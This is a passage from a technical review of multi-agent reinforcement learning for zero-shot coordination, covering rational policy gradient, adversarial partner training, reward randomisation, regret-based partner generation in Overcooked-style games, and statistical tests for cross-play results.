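An earlier analysis examined the structure of the game instead of trained policies. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, call two partners strategically equivalent if they have exactly the same best responses. A player who knows which class its partner belongs to knows everything about the partner that matters for choosing a best response. For short Overcooked tasks of 7 to 11 steps, they calculated the classes exactly, working backwards from the last step:

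| Task | Classes | What distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 1 | Nothing |
| "Cramped" | 2 | Who collects the onions first |
| "Schelling" | 2 | Who takes the useful central square first |
| "Locked-in", cooks see each other | 2 | Who fetches the onion and who the tomato |
| "Locked-in", cooks cannot see each other | 6 | Who fetches which, and when the tomato goes in |

The result for Coordination Ring is surprising because the cooks can divide the ingredients, choose a pot and walk around the central island in several ways. But they can see each other, so a single policy can watch what its partner does and respond optimally without prior agreement. In "Locked-in", where the onion must enter the pot exactly one step after the tomato, blocking the view triples the number of classes. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that conventions matter in Overcooked only when the players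 must choose simultaneously between incompatible optimal plans, which is rare.

For most of these tasks, including Coordination Ring, the calculation covered only partners that respond well even in situations that never arise in normal play, which trained policies often do not. The single class in Coordination Ring therefore shows that the task does not force policies into incompatible conventions, but policies from separate runs may still fail to cooperate. This fits the finding that better state coverage removes many of the failures in that layout.

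The "Cramped" task has two classes, so small Overcooked kitchens can contain some conflict. If both cooks head for the same place at once, they may lose a step or two. That could mean one fewer delivery in a nine-step task, but a much smaller loss in a full game, where the cooks can see what happened and carry on.

### Cooperation across seeds

Lauffer and colleagues also tested whether RPG produces policies that work with other methods' policies. They trained adversarial diversity with and without RPG, and self-play with a small and a large entropy bonus, using five seeds for each of the four setups. Each adversarial diversity run produced two policies. They then paired every policy with every other and averaged the results over 1,000 games per pairing.

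In Cramped Room and Forced Coordination, the self-play policies often worked well with others of their own kind but scored close to zero with policies from other methods. In Forced Coordination, even the two groups of self-play policies were completely incompatible with each other. The RPG policies scored almost perfectly with any partner when they played the cook who receives the onions. Self-play policies relied on their partner passing onions in one particular way, while RPG policies adapted to any. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, RPG policies also scored much higher with one another than self-play policies did, although not perfectly.

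The advantage was smaller in two simplified versions of Hanabi, with three and four colours. Self-play with a large entropy bonus already gave good agreement between policies trained from different seeds, perhaps because the game was simpler or because the policies had no memory.

These experiments show that RPG works well as a whole, but not which part is responsible. An RPG policy trains with the likely partners of its own copy, as seen through the manipulator, and with another base agent, so it probably encounters more states than a self-play policy. Comparing RPG with state augmentation, or with partner-play alone, would show how much the manipulators contribute.

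### Two attacks on the same victim

Lauffer and colleagues looked for weaknesses in finished policies by freezing each one and training adversaries against it. They used a version of STORM where agents cannot see their partner's position, which makes adapting harder. An unconstrained adversary minimised the victim's reward. A rational adversary did the same under RPG, learning only from games with its manipulator and a few with the victim.

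A third type of adversary used regret, meaning the reward that the victim missed. This attack adds another learner, the antagonist, which tries to cooperate with the adversary. The manipulator then guides the adversary to maximise

J(adversary, antagonist) − J(adversary, victim)

An adversary that refuses to cooperate with anyone gains nothing, because the antagonist scores badly too. The method is based on an algorithm called PAIRED, which can also train the victim. These are the victims' average scores:

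| How the victim was trained | Score in training | Unconstrained attack | Rational attack | Rational regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| PAIRED with RPG | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
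| Diversity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The unconstrained adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins, so the scores did not reveal any differences between the victims. The victims from adversarial training and diversity without RPG had learned nothing useful because sabotage had ruined their training.

One failed attack is weak evidence that a policy is robust. The self-play victim looked robust with the rational adversary, scoring 0.96, but scored only 0.16 with the regret-based one. An ideal rational attack would have reduced the score to 0.16 or less, since it could have chosen the adversary that the regret-based attack found. The actual attack left the score at 0.96 because its training failed to find that adversary.

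Diversity training with RPG gave no real protection here, although its policies adapted well to partners they could see. PAIRED and adversarial training with RPG did much better, but their scores are not guaranteed minimums. If a victim cannot tell which colour its partner is collecting, it will earn 0.5 or less with at least one of two partners, all-red or all-green. A score of 0.84 therefore means either that the victim had some clue, such as which coins had disappeared, or that both attacks missed its worst partner.

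### The adversary that walks anticlockwise

The most striking attack was in Cramped Room, against a self-play policy that scored 240 with a copy of itself and always walked clockwise around its partner. An unconstrained adversary defeated this policy by blocking the plate dispenser, while the rational adversary learned to walk anticlockwise. When the self-play policy met the rational adversary, each waited for the other to move out of the way, and the average score fell to 4.6, or about one delivery every four games.

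The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft, Lauffer and colleagues reported that the attack succeeded in two of five runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1. The published paper gives only the lower score, and they describe it as zero on the project page. The attack proves that the victim has a serious weakness, but not that a typical rational adversary would find it.

It also contradicts the paper's claim that policies in Cramped Room score badly together only if training gives them an incentive to sabotage. The anticlockwise adversary learned to earn reward with its manipulator and, in a few games, with the victim. It had no direct incentive to lower the score, but the victim lost 98% of its points.

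A clash between two conventions, with one cook walking clockwise and the other anticlockwise, need not lose them nearly all of their deliveries. The choice of direction is arbitrary, and either should work if both cooks follow it. Drivers must likewise agree on the left or the right, but they have to choose before they meet, whereas these cooks can see each other the whole time. A cook that usually walks clockwise could step aside when it sees its partner coming the other way, which would add only a few steps at each meeting.

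The victim's brittleness therefore explains most of the loss. V, the average return lost because one policy must suit two partners, should be small for partners moving in opposite directions if they can give way. The RPG policies that adapt to each other in the same layout make this more plausible. Pairing one of them with the anticlockwise adversary would test it directly.

The adversary is brittle too, since it also fails to step aside. A policy that walks anticlockwise with its manipulator but gives way to a clockwise partner would be just as good a response to the manipulator. The constraint does not distinguish this policy from the adversary, because the two differ only in situations that the manipulator never creates. The adversarial objective favours the one that does not give way, so a policy can count as rational and still behave harmfully off-path.

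### What the constraint lets through

A best response to some partner need not be part of any equilibrium. Take this invented game:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

The constraint allows D because D is the best response to a partner that plays B. But B is always worse than A, so no sensible partner would play it, and the only equilibrium is A and C. Game theorists exclude actions like D with a stronger condition, rationalisability, which requires the partner's action to also be a best response to some action, which must itself be a best response, and so on.

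Partners that make success impossible create a larger loophole. In STORM, a partner that never collects a coin earns the team zero whatever the other agent does. Every policy gets the same return with this partner, so every policy is a best response to it, including another one that never collects coins. In Cramped Room, a cook that completely blocks the plate dispenser for the whole game has the same effect. Taken literally, the constraint therefore allows every policy in both games, including the sabotage it was designed to prevent.

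In practice, RPG does better than its formal constraint requires because it trains policies on rewards. In diversity training, the manipulator's objective includes the base agent's self-play score, so a manipulator that made success impossible would teach the base agent nothing and score badly itself. In an attack, the manipulator's objective doesn't reward it for being useful to the base agent. But if every action earns the same with the manipulator, the base agent can learn only from partner-play, its games with the victim, which reward cooperation. This may matter in real training runs, because Lauffer and colleagues mention in the earlier draft that poor settings could cause a manipulator to collapse and earn very little reward.

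Handshakes are another problem. In the two-stage handshake game, Handshake-a is a best response to its own copy, so it meets the constraint. Whether partner-play removes it depends on the other agent. Suppose Handshake-a trains with a manipulator that behaves like its copy, with a weight of 0.9, and with another agent, with a weight of 0.1:

| Behaviour after mismatched signals | Other agent always works | Other agent is Handshake-b |
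|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0 |
| Work | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10.0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 |

Partner-play makes refusing to cooperate unprofitable when the partner is willing, but idling is still the better choice with another handshake policy, so neither agent has a reason to change alone. The diversity objective would favour this outcome, since both agents earn 10 with their own copies and 0 with each other. A manipulator could encourage it by occasionally sending the wrong signal and then idling. Lauffer and colleagues saw no such behaviour in their experiments, but neither the constraint nor partner-play rules it out.

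Partner-play still has an advantage over the constraint, because maximising the weighted return means finding a best response to a partner that is usually the manipulator but sometimes the other agent. A fully trained policy must therefore respond well in situations that the other agent brings about. If the two still score badly after training together, as in STORM, unfamiliar states are a less likely explanation. This holds only for partners included in training, so an unfamiliar partner can still expose brittle behaviour.

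### Baselines, cost and later work

Lauffer and colleagues compared RPG with self-play, CoMeDi and the unconstrained versions of adversarial training, adversarial attacks, PAIRED and adversarial diversity. CoMeDi is the only earlier remedy for sabotage named in their results. They report no results for ADVERSITY, so its falling diversity weight remains untested against RPG. They also left out Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play, which aim for robustness without rewarding incompatibility.

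RPG is not guaranteed to converge to policies that satisfy the constraint, and Lauffer and colleagues call it only an approximate solution in the earlier draft. A base agent takes gradient steps towards a best response to a manipulator that keeps changing, so it may never reach one. Anyone claiming that a finished policy is rational would have to check it separately, for example by freezing the last manipulator and training a new partner for it to see whether the return improves.

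Estimates of the manipulators' gradients also vary a lot between samples, so training needs large batches of games. In the experiments, adversarial diversity took about twice as long as self-play because it trained two agents, and adding manipulators slowed training by about another factor of three. The extra computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents in training. Lauffer and colleagues used a simple actor-critic algorithm instead of PPO because PPO limits the size of policy changes, which might interfere with gradients through the learning step.

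Other researchers still train cooperative agents with adversaries. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) gives each agent an adversary that chooses the other players' actions, and derives learning rules for both under risk-adjusted objectives. These objectives differ from the rationality constraint, so good results with them would not confirm that RPG removes sabotage. Replicating the Cramped Room attack would be more informative, especially with more seeds and a report of how well the anticlockwise adversary plays with a copy of itself.

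## Finding conventions by changing the rewards or the pool of partners

LIPO, CoMeDi and rational policy gradient all reward low cross-play scores in some form, so they need a way to limit sabotage. Other search methods vary either the game's rewards during training or the partners a policy trains with.

### Reward randomisation in the stag hunt

Tang and colleagues train policies in many versions of a game that differ only in their rewards, then evaluate and fine-tune those policies under the original rewards. The method is meant to find stable equilibria that ordinary training rarely reaches.

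Their main example is the stag hunt, where each player has a separate reward. Suppose the penalty for hunting stag alone is severe:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | −50, 3 |
| Hare | 3, −50 | 1, 1 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns 4q − 50(1 − q) on average and hunting hare earns 3q + (1 − q). Stag is better only if q is above 51/52, or about 98%. Policy gradient algorithms shift a policy towards actions that raise its return, so they make a hunter less likely to choose stag whenever the partner's q is below this threshold. If each hunter starts with a random probability between 0 and 1, both start below the threshold 96% of the time, and training then ends with both hunting hare, so the better equilibrium emerges in at most 4% of runs. Tang and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, which shrinks as the penalty for hunting stag alone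 grows.

Now suppose that a program draws all four payoffs at random between −1 and 1, using the same four for both hunters. There are four equally likely cases:

| Better choice if partner hunts stag | Better choice if partner hunts hare | How often training ends with both hunting stag |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | Always |
| Stag | Hare | Half the time |
| Hare | Stag | Never |
| Hare | Hare | Never |

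The second row follows from symmetry, because swapping the names of the two actions leaves the distribution of payoffs unchanged. So a random draw leads both hunters to stag with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The probability that none of ten draws leads both to stag is 0.9%, however severe the penalty in the original game. Tang and colleagues prove that the probability of missing this outcome falls exponentially with the number of draws.

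### What survival under the original rewards shows

When the original payoffs return, two hunters who both choose stag have no reason to change, since switching alone would reduce a hunter's payoff from 4 to 3. Other policies from altered games do not last. In the table's third row, one hunter learns to choose stag and the other hare. Under the original payoffs, the stag hunter would get −50 and soon switch. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may stop being an equilibrium in the original game, so they fine-tune it.

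Fine-tuning lets both players abandon behaviour that only the altered rewards made worthwhile. If a player could gain by taking another action more often, and still tries it occasionally, training will make that action more common. A pair whose behaviour stays the same through long fine-tuning is therefore probably close to an equilibrium.

The test can miss a better plan that requires many changes at once, because policy gradient makes small changes. Policy gradient also leaves off-path behaviour alone, because it makes those changes only in situations that the pair visits. Two copies of a handshake policy would pass the test, because neither can gain by abandoning the handshake. A stronger test would freeze one player and train a new partner for it from scratch, but Tang and colleagues report no such test. It also matters whether the pair kept its plan or drifted to another equilibrium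 during fine-tuning, which comparing its behaviour before and after would show.

A policy that doesn't survive fine-tuning may still have been part of an equilibrium. Suppose exploration makes both stag hunters choose hare 3% of the time. Stag then earns 0.97 × 4 − 0.03 × 50 = 2.38 on average, while hare earns 0.97 × 3 + 0.03 × 1 = 2.94. Fine-tuning will push both hunters towards hare, even though it is a strict equilibrium for both to hunt stag.

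The same reasoning works in games with a shared reward. In Hu and colleagues' lever game, self-play never settles on the lever worth 0.9, because nine others are worth 1. If a program drew the ten values at random, this lever would be the best in a tenth of the draws. Two players who had learned to pull it would keep pulling it under the original rewards, since a player who switched alone would earn nothing. Randomisation would also find the other nine levers, which are relabelled copies of one convention, so the method still needs a separate test for symmetry.

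Reward randomisation never rewards a policy for an unfamiliar partner's failure. A policy could still learn sabotage by accident if an altered game rewarded a harmful action, and fine-tuning might not remove this behaviour from situations the pair no longer visits.

### Grid worlds and Agar.io

Tang and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds. In Monster-Hunt, two agents share a 5-by-5 grid with a monster and two apples. Eating an apple earns an agent 2 points. Catching the monster together earns both agents 5, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2.

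Agents in ordinary training avoid the monster, and a rough calculation shows why. If the partner's position were random, it would be in the right cell 1 time in 25, so meeting the monster would earn 0.04 × 5 − 0.96 × 2 = −1.72 points on average. If an altered game removes the reward for apples and the penalty, the average becomes 0.2. The agents then have a reason to approach the monster and can learn to do so together.

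In Escalation, both agents earn a point for each step they spend together on a lit cell, which keeps moving to a neighbouring cell. An agent that steps on it alone loses 0.9 points for every consecutive step the two have just spent there together. Leaving together after any number of steps is an equilibrium, because an agent that stays alone loses points. If one agent plans to leave after three steps and the other after five, the second loses 2.7 points when the first leaves. Fine-tuning could preserve both plans, but few people would call leaving after five steps instead of three a new way to play.

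The third test was Agar.io, an online game in which players steer cells that grow by eating food and smaller cells. Two players can hunt together, but either may also eat the other. In all these games, standard policy gradient algorithms, even with advanced exploration techniques, always converged to the same equilibrium, which gave every player a lower payoff than they could have had. Reward randomisation found several strategies that people could easily interpret. Fine-tuning the best of them raised payoffs further, and training against the whole set produced an agent that adapted to its opponents.

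Visible behaviour, such as two agents hunting together, is stronger evidence of a new strategy than a low cross-play score. But searching by changing the rewards covers only the rewards that designers choose to vary. In Monster-Hunt, these are the values of a few listed events, so a strategy that depends on another event may remain hard to find.

*Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* describes a follow-up that changes the reward during training. The new policy learns from the game's own reward when a sequence of play differs enough from what earlier policies would do, and otherwise gets a reward for being different. The method found a wide range of strategies in stag-hunt games and the video game StarCraft II. Training on the game's own reward favours competent policies, but the method measures novelty by behaviour, so two compatible plans that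 take different routes could count as two discoveries.

Kang and colleagues' state blocking also changes the rewards, by penalising entry to certain states. A partner that avoids a useful doorway because of a penalty may not be playing an equilibrium of the original game. Fine-tuning the partner without the penalty would help to check this.

### Pools from checkpoints and entropy bonuses

Fictitious Co-Play builds its pool from separate self-play runs and their checkpoints, and leaves the reward unchanged. It does not reward policies for being incompatible, so it creates no incentive to sabotage, but it also does not search for rare conventions. An early checkpoint may follow no convention at all and may not be close to an equilibrium.

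Strouse and colleagues judged Fictitious Co-Play by its scores with trained partners and people. Later tests suggest that such scores depend heavily on where the partners come from. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) found that Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with evaluation partners trained by independent PPO. These partners probably resembled those in its own pool. In *PopGen* (2026), agents trained by ordinary self-play and agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play both scored zero with their worst held-out partners in Overcooked and one other task.

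In 2023, Zhao and colleagues introduced Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), which adds a bonus for variety based on the entropy, or unpredictability, of the pool's average policy. Sriraman and colleagues describe the bonus as encouraging the pool to cover all states and actions. In the driving game, suppose one policy always keeps left and another always keeps right. Their average picks each side half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Two policies that each choose a side by tossing a fair coin have the same average and get the same bonus.

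The game's reward distinguishes these two pools because the first pair earns 1 in self-play and the second earns only 0.5. It would not distinguish two Overcooked teams that take different routes but cook equally well. So MEP can improve state coverage without finding incompatible conventions, and its objective does not guarantee an equilibrium or a new convention.

Training a generalist with a more varied pool of partners does not reliably help it coordinate with new ones. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trained a generalist with a pool designed for both quality and diversity. The pool's behaviour was more varied, but the generalist coordinated worse with new partners. Across several measures, diversity was a poor predictor of success. Pools that helped the generalist learn to model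 its partners were more useful.

*PopGen* reports the opposite pattern: larger pools raised the score with the worst held-out partner. The larger pools were also more diverse, but the improvement may have come from something other than diversity. Generalists trained with some pools rarely needed to fetch onions, and then failed to fetch them for held-out partners. A low cross-play score could easily make this missing skill look like a clash of conventions.

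### Best-response diversity

*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2023) presents BRDiv, a method for finding partners that require different responses. BRDiv trains each partner alongside a policy meant to be its best response. It rewards high returns within these pairs and low returns when the pairs swap members. The aim is close to that of a minimum coverage set, since a new partner is worth adding if no existing response suits it.

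The weakness is that a single policy may suit both partners even if neither trained response does. In the two-stage handshake game, for example, Handshake-a and Always-Work each earn 10 points with a copy of themselves and lose 11 points when they swap partners, but a single policy can earn 10 with both.

BRDiv's only safeguard against sabotage is high returns within each pair, but a policy can sabotage policies from other pairs without lowering those returns. Low scores when responses are swapped between pairs therefore show that the trained responses are poor substitutes for each other, but not that the partners follow incompatible conventions.

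### Regret as a signal for choosing partners

ROTATE generates partners that are difficult for the current generalist and then trains the generalist to cope with them. It measures difficulty by cooperative regret, the best return that anyone could get with the partner minus the return that the generalist gets:

regret(a, b) = max over x of J(x, b) − J(a, b)

Here a is the generalist and b is the partner. For any fixed set of partners, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return, because the first term does not depend on a. Regret becomes useful when the algorithm also chooses the partners, because the algorithm gets no credit for choosing a partner with which everyone scores zero.

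Regret alone can still lead to bad partners. Wang and colleagues give this example, in which the generalist picks the row and the partner the column:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

Every generalist has zero regret with a partner that plays X. With a partner that plays Y, a generalist that chooses A with probability p has a regret of 1 − p. A partner that maximises regret therefore plays Y, which reduces the score from 5 to at most 1.

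To prevent this, they add λ times the partner's best possible return to its objective. X then scores 5λ and Y scores 1 − p + λ, so X is always better if λ is above 1/4. They also prove a general bound. A partner that maximises this objective must be able to earn, with its best response, at least

λ/(λ + 1) × R_max + 1/(λ + 1) × R_min

R_max is the highest return that any partner can earn with its best response, and R_min is the lowest that any partner can earn with the generalist. With λ = 1, the partner must be able to reach at least the midpoint between R_min and R_max.

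This does not rule out handshakes, because it concerns only the return from the start of the game. Suppose the generalist is Always-Work. Handshake-a has a best return of 10 but earns −1 with this generalist, so its regret is 11 and its objective is 11 + 10λ. A cooperative partner that signals a and always works has no regret and scores 10λ, which is lower than the handshake's score for every value of λ.

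### Mixed state distributions

Wang and colleagues therefore measure regret and competence from later states too. Half of these states come from games between the partner and its best response, and half from games between the partner and the generalist. The full objective is

regret from self-play states + regret from cross-play states + λ₁ × best return from cross-play states + λ₂ × best return from self-play states

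with each term an average over the states named. If a partner becomes useless after an unfamiliar signal, its best possible return from that point falls, which now lowers the objective. To obtain the data, the algorithm restarts self-play from saved cross-play states, or switches players partway through a game, as CoMeDi does.

A calculation for the handshake game, not in the paper, shows that the safeguard depends on the weights. Half the states in each kind of game come before the signals and half after. Adding up the terms gives

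Handshake-a: 11.5 + 5λ₁ + 10λ₂

cooperative partner: 10λ₁ + 10λ₂

Cooperation is better only if λ₁ is above 2.3. The threshold is high because half the states come before the signals, and in those states a failed handshake still counts as regret. If the players had to wait 18 steps between signalling and working, most states would come after the signals, and the threshold would drop to about 0.22.

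Wang and colleagues prove a second bound for this objective, but it only covers average competence over the visited states. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, a partner must reach at least the midpoint between a highest and a lowest average return, which it could do while being excellent in most states and useless in a few. The proof also assumes that training finds the best possible partner, which a real run may not do.

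Sabotage can be defined as a property of a training objective rather than of a policy. For example, a robot cook in a narrow corridor might stop for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. A designer may have trained it to stop for safety, or an objective may have rewarded it for ruining games with strangers. The behaviour can be identical in both cases, so experiments on a frozen policy can show that the robot becomes useless, but not why.

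Their requirement also differs from the rationality constraint of Lauffer and colleagues, which does not restrict off-path behaviour. Conversely, a partner that is competent everywhere may not be an exact best response to any partner.

### What the ROTATE experiments measured

A five-step matrix game tested the safeguard directly. In each step, the players earn 1 if both choose H or both choose T, and 0 if one chooses H and the other T. A third action, S, takes 1 point from both players and ends the game. Since play continues only after the four combinations of H and T, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 histories after which a player must choose. Partners trained to maximise regret only from the start of the game chose S almost every time after more than a third of these histories. ROTATE's partners almost never chose S after any of them. Because the test covers every history, including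 those that ordinary play would never reach, it gives better evidence about off-path sabotage than a sample of games could.

Wang and colleagues then tested generalists in the five original Overcooked layouts and in Level-Based Foraging, where two agents collect apples in a grid world. Each task had 9 to 13 evaluation partners, made with independent PPO, BRDiv and hand-written rules. ROTATE had the highest average score on five of the six tasks, over six training seeds. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, a layout where each cook can make soup alone. There, a method that simply minimised the generalist's return did best.

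CoMeDi was the strongest of the earlier methods overall and scored about as well as ROTATE in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. CoMeDi's scores there came mainly from playing with the independent PPO partners, while ROTATE's were more even across partners.

More competent training partners did not always help. In Counter Circuit, raising λ₁ and λ₂ increased the generalist's training score, but intermediate values gave the best results with new partners. In Level-Based Foraging, higher values improved both. Keeping earlier partners in the training pool helped on every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

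These scores show better generalisation, which could come from new conventions, better state coverage or more practice with difficult partners. Wang and colleagues also inspected the partners generated in Level-Based Foraging and Counter Circuit. They found conventions that people could interpret, mostly competent partners and no handshake sabotage. This evidence is more direct than the scores, but a convention that people recognise may not be new to the game, and may differ from a known one only in its labels.

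### Restricting what the adversary can choose

If an adversary can choose only from partners that never sabotage, it cannot train a generalist to expect sabotage. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GOAT, which uses a generative model trained to imitate cooperative partners. The adversary searches the partners this model can simulate for ones that give the generalist high regret. The model stays frozen, so the adversary cannot train it to sabotage.

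This safeguard depends on the examples the model learned from. A model that has learned from players with handshakes may reproduce them, and one that has never seen a convention may be unable to generate it. The model might also blend two conventions, but selecting partners by regret helps to avoid these blends. In the driving game, a partner that blends left and right might toss a coin to choose a side. Every generalist earns 0.5 with this partner, which is the most anyone can earn, so the regret is zero. The adversary will prefer a partner that always keeps left, because it gives a driver who keeps right a regret of 1.

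Chaudhary and colleagues first tested GOAT in a one-step matrix game with several good solutions. It found and used all the rewarding regions, while the comparison methods got stuck or gave some regions the wrong weight. Because the designers know the solutions in advance, this game tests whether the search recovers different conventions. In Overcooked, GOAT cooperated significantly better with new human partners and outperformed five other methods, but these scores don't show which conventions were involved.

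Unsupervised partner design, a 2025 method from Ruhdorfer and colleagues, builds partners by mixing the generalist's own policy with biased random behaviour, so it needs no pool of trained partners. It gives priority to the partners with which the generalist's results vary most. If each game ends in success or failure and the generalist succeeds with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half and zero when the generalist always succeeds or always fails.

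Partners with whom the generalist never succeeds drop out, whether or not they are sabotaging. This would include a partner with a real convention that the generalist has never matched. Mixing in random actions can take the generalist to unfamiliar states but is unlikely to produce a long, coherent plan that it does not already know. The published tests, in Overcooked and with people, measure performance with partners rather than the discovery of conventions.

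An even narrower adversary chooses only how often each partner appears. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train a policy against the most difficult distribution over partners. In tests that included cooperative cooking tasks, this policy was more robust than those trained with self-play, fictitious play or best-response learning. Such an adversary cannot add a saboteur to the pool, but if the pool already contains one, an adversary that minimises return may choose that partner every time.

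Regret is low for a partner with whom no policy can do well, but it can still be high when partners' conventions conflict. A driver who cannot see which side others prefer will have a regret of at least 0.5 with either the left-hand or the right-hand drivers. Wang and colleagues sample ROTATE's earlier partners evenly because focusing on the worst ones could waste training on conflicts that the generalist cannot resolve.

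### Partners with limited abilities

Some methods from 2026 vary what partners are able to do. Sriraman and colleagues point out that a generalist trained only with fixed partners learns to follow whatever convention its partner uses, even a poor one. Suppose a partner usually follows a convention worth 5 points but could also follow one worth 10. The generalist will follow the 5-point convention, because no partner changed its convention during training.

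ConventionPlay trains a generalist policy with a pool that includes partners able to adapt to some conventions but not others. The generalist learns to try a better convention first and fall back if the partner cannot follow. When test partners could follow several conventions, it outperformed Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and a method that trains successive levels of best responses. The method starts from conventions already in a self-play pool, so this result concerns choosing among them. Finding new ones still depends on how researchers build the pool.

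*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) limits its training partners according to research on human perception and movement. These partners behave broadly like real players but vary less. Agents trained with them matched the strongest comparison methods in cross-play. Their performance did not drop when the procedure for generating partners changed, whereas population-based training and Fictitious Co-Play got worse. A planned study with people will test whether the cross-play ranking also holds for human partners.

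Researchers can also vary the partners and the environment together. Jha and colleagues tried this but, according to Zhang and colleagues, could not get good performance with standard models. Zhang and colleagues investigated which techniques would make the combination work. If a policy trained this way does better with unfamiliar partners, finding out whether new conventions or wider state coverage caused the improvement requires a comparison that varies only one of them.

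## Experiments that separate the explanations

A laboratory can test a finished candidate policy directly, whatever method produced it. The tests below are ordered from least to most compute. The first only replay games between frozen policies, later ones train a partner for the frozen candidate, and the last train the candidate further or repeat its training from the start.

This section uses an invented example. Two cooks work in a kitchen whose left half mirrors its right half, and they walk around a counter in the middle. A game lasts 400 steps and each delivery earns 20 points. The laboratory already has a policy, called the old policy, which scores 200 when paired with a copy of itself. The laboratory then trains a candidate with a diversity term that rewards it for scoring low when paired with the old policy. The candidate also scores 200 with a copy of itself, but the two policies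 score only 10 together.

### How certain is the gap?

Interpreting a score of 10 requires a baseline from the same game. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found that policies overfit to their training partners more severely when they could see less of the game. In the example, ten ordinary self-play runs average 110 when paired with one another, so the candidate's 10 is unusually low.

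A claim about this one candidate requires enough games to measure its scores accurately and enough old policies to compare it with. A claim that a training method finds new conventions also requires several training runs, and averages over those runs are easy to misread.

Ten seeds form 45 pairs, but the 45 scores are not independent, because each seed takes part in nine of them. One poor policy therefore lowers nine scores at once. In a simple model, the score of seeds i and j is

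Xᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, sᵢ is how much better or worse seed i does with partners in general, and eᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to the pair. If s has variance σₛ² and e has variance σₑ², the average cross-play score of n seeds has variance

4σₛ²/n + 2σₑ²/(n(n − 1))

Playing more games per pair does not reduce the first term. If there are ten seeds and both standard deviations are 20 points, the standard error of the average is 13 points. Treating the 45 scores as independent gives 5.2 points, which makes the result look more than twice as precise as it is.

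In Gessler and colleagues' experiment, ordinary self-play policies in Counter Circuit averaged 59 in cross-play, with a standard deviation of 57 across pairings. Under this model, the standard error of that average is about 8.5 if all the variation is specific to pairs and about 25 if it all comes from seeds. State augmentation raised the average to 140, a large improvement under either assumption. But the ten augmented policies took their starting states from one shared buffer, so they are not ten independent runs of the method. Measuring how much the improvement varies would require several such groups of ten.

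Resampling by seed takes account of the dependence without relying on the model:

1. Draw n seeds at random from the n available, allowing repeats.
2. Collect the scores between the drawn seeds, leaving out any pairing of a seed with itself.
3. Average these scores.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If the candidates and the old policies come from separate sets of runs, the laboratory should resample each set separately. If a method trains each policy to be incompatible with the earlier ones, the whole sequence counts as one run. Resampling cannot make up for having too few seeds. Three seeds allow only ten different draws, ignoring order, and three of those repeat a single seed, so they contain no cross-play scores.

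### Relabelling and counting harmful actions

The relabelling check needs only a few more games. The laboratory pairs the candidate with the mirror image of the old policy, in both seats, and compares the result with the two self-play scores. In the example, the better seating scores 14, which does not match the self-play scores. A brittle candidate could also produce this result, so the check is worth repeating later.

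Swapping seats can matter even in a kitchen without mirror symmetry. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, two cooks share the reward for handling onions, but each incurs a private cost for moving and for collisions. Ordinary training with independent PPO always ended with one cook working and the other avoiding movement. The cross-play matrix looked like a checkerboard because two idle cooks completed no work when paired.

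A smaller game from the same paper shows why. Both players gain 1 if at least one of them works, but each player who works loses 0.4. If only one works, the worker gets 0.6 and the idler gets 1. If both idle, they get nothing. Which player works is a convention, and swapping seats turns one convention into the other. Averaging over both seatings would hide this pattern.

Counting harmful actions takes just as little effort. In the kitchen, the laboratory could count the steps a cook spends blocking the plate dispenser while soup is ready, using the candidate's games with a copy of itself as the control. The candidate does this on 2% of steps with either partner, so there is no sign of obvious sabotage. However, the count would not detect a cook that stopped fetching onions.

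### Forced errors and noise

The laboratory can also force an error and measure how quickly a team recovers. It replaces the action of the candidate's copy with a wrong one at a random step, then counts the steps until deliveries return to their usual rate. As a control, it forces the same errors on the old policy and its copy, because some errors slow deliveries however well a team responds.

Noise extends this to repeated errors. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, replaced a partner's action with a fixed one, such as always moving in the same direction, with probability δ at each step. They measured retention,

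R(δ)/R(0)

which is the return with noise divided by the return without it, over 200 games at each noise level. In Overcooked, some moderately risk-averse policies retained 60–80% of their return at δ = 0.3, while other policies, including those trained to find Nash equilibria, retained less than 40%.

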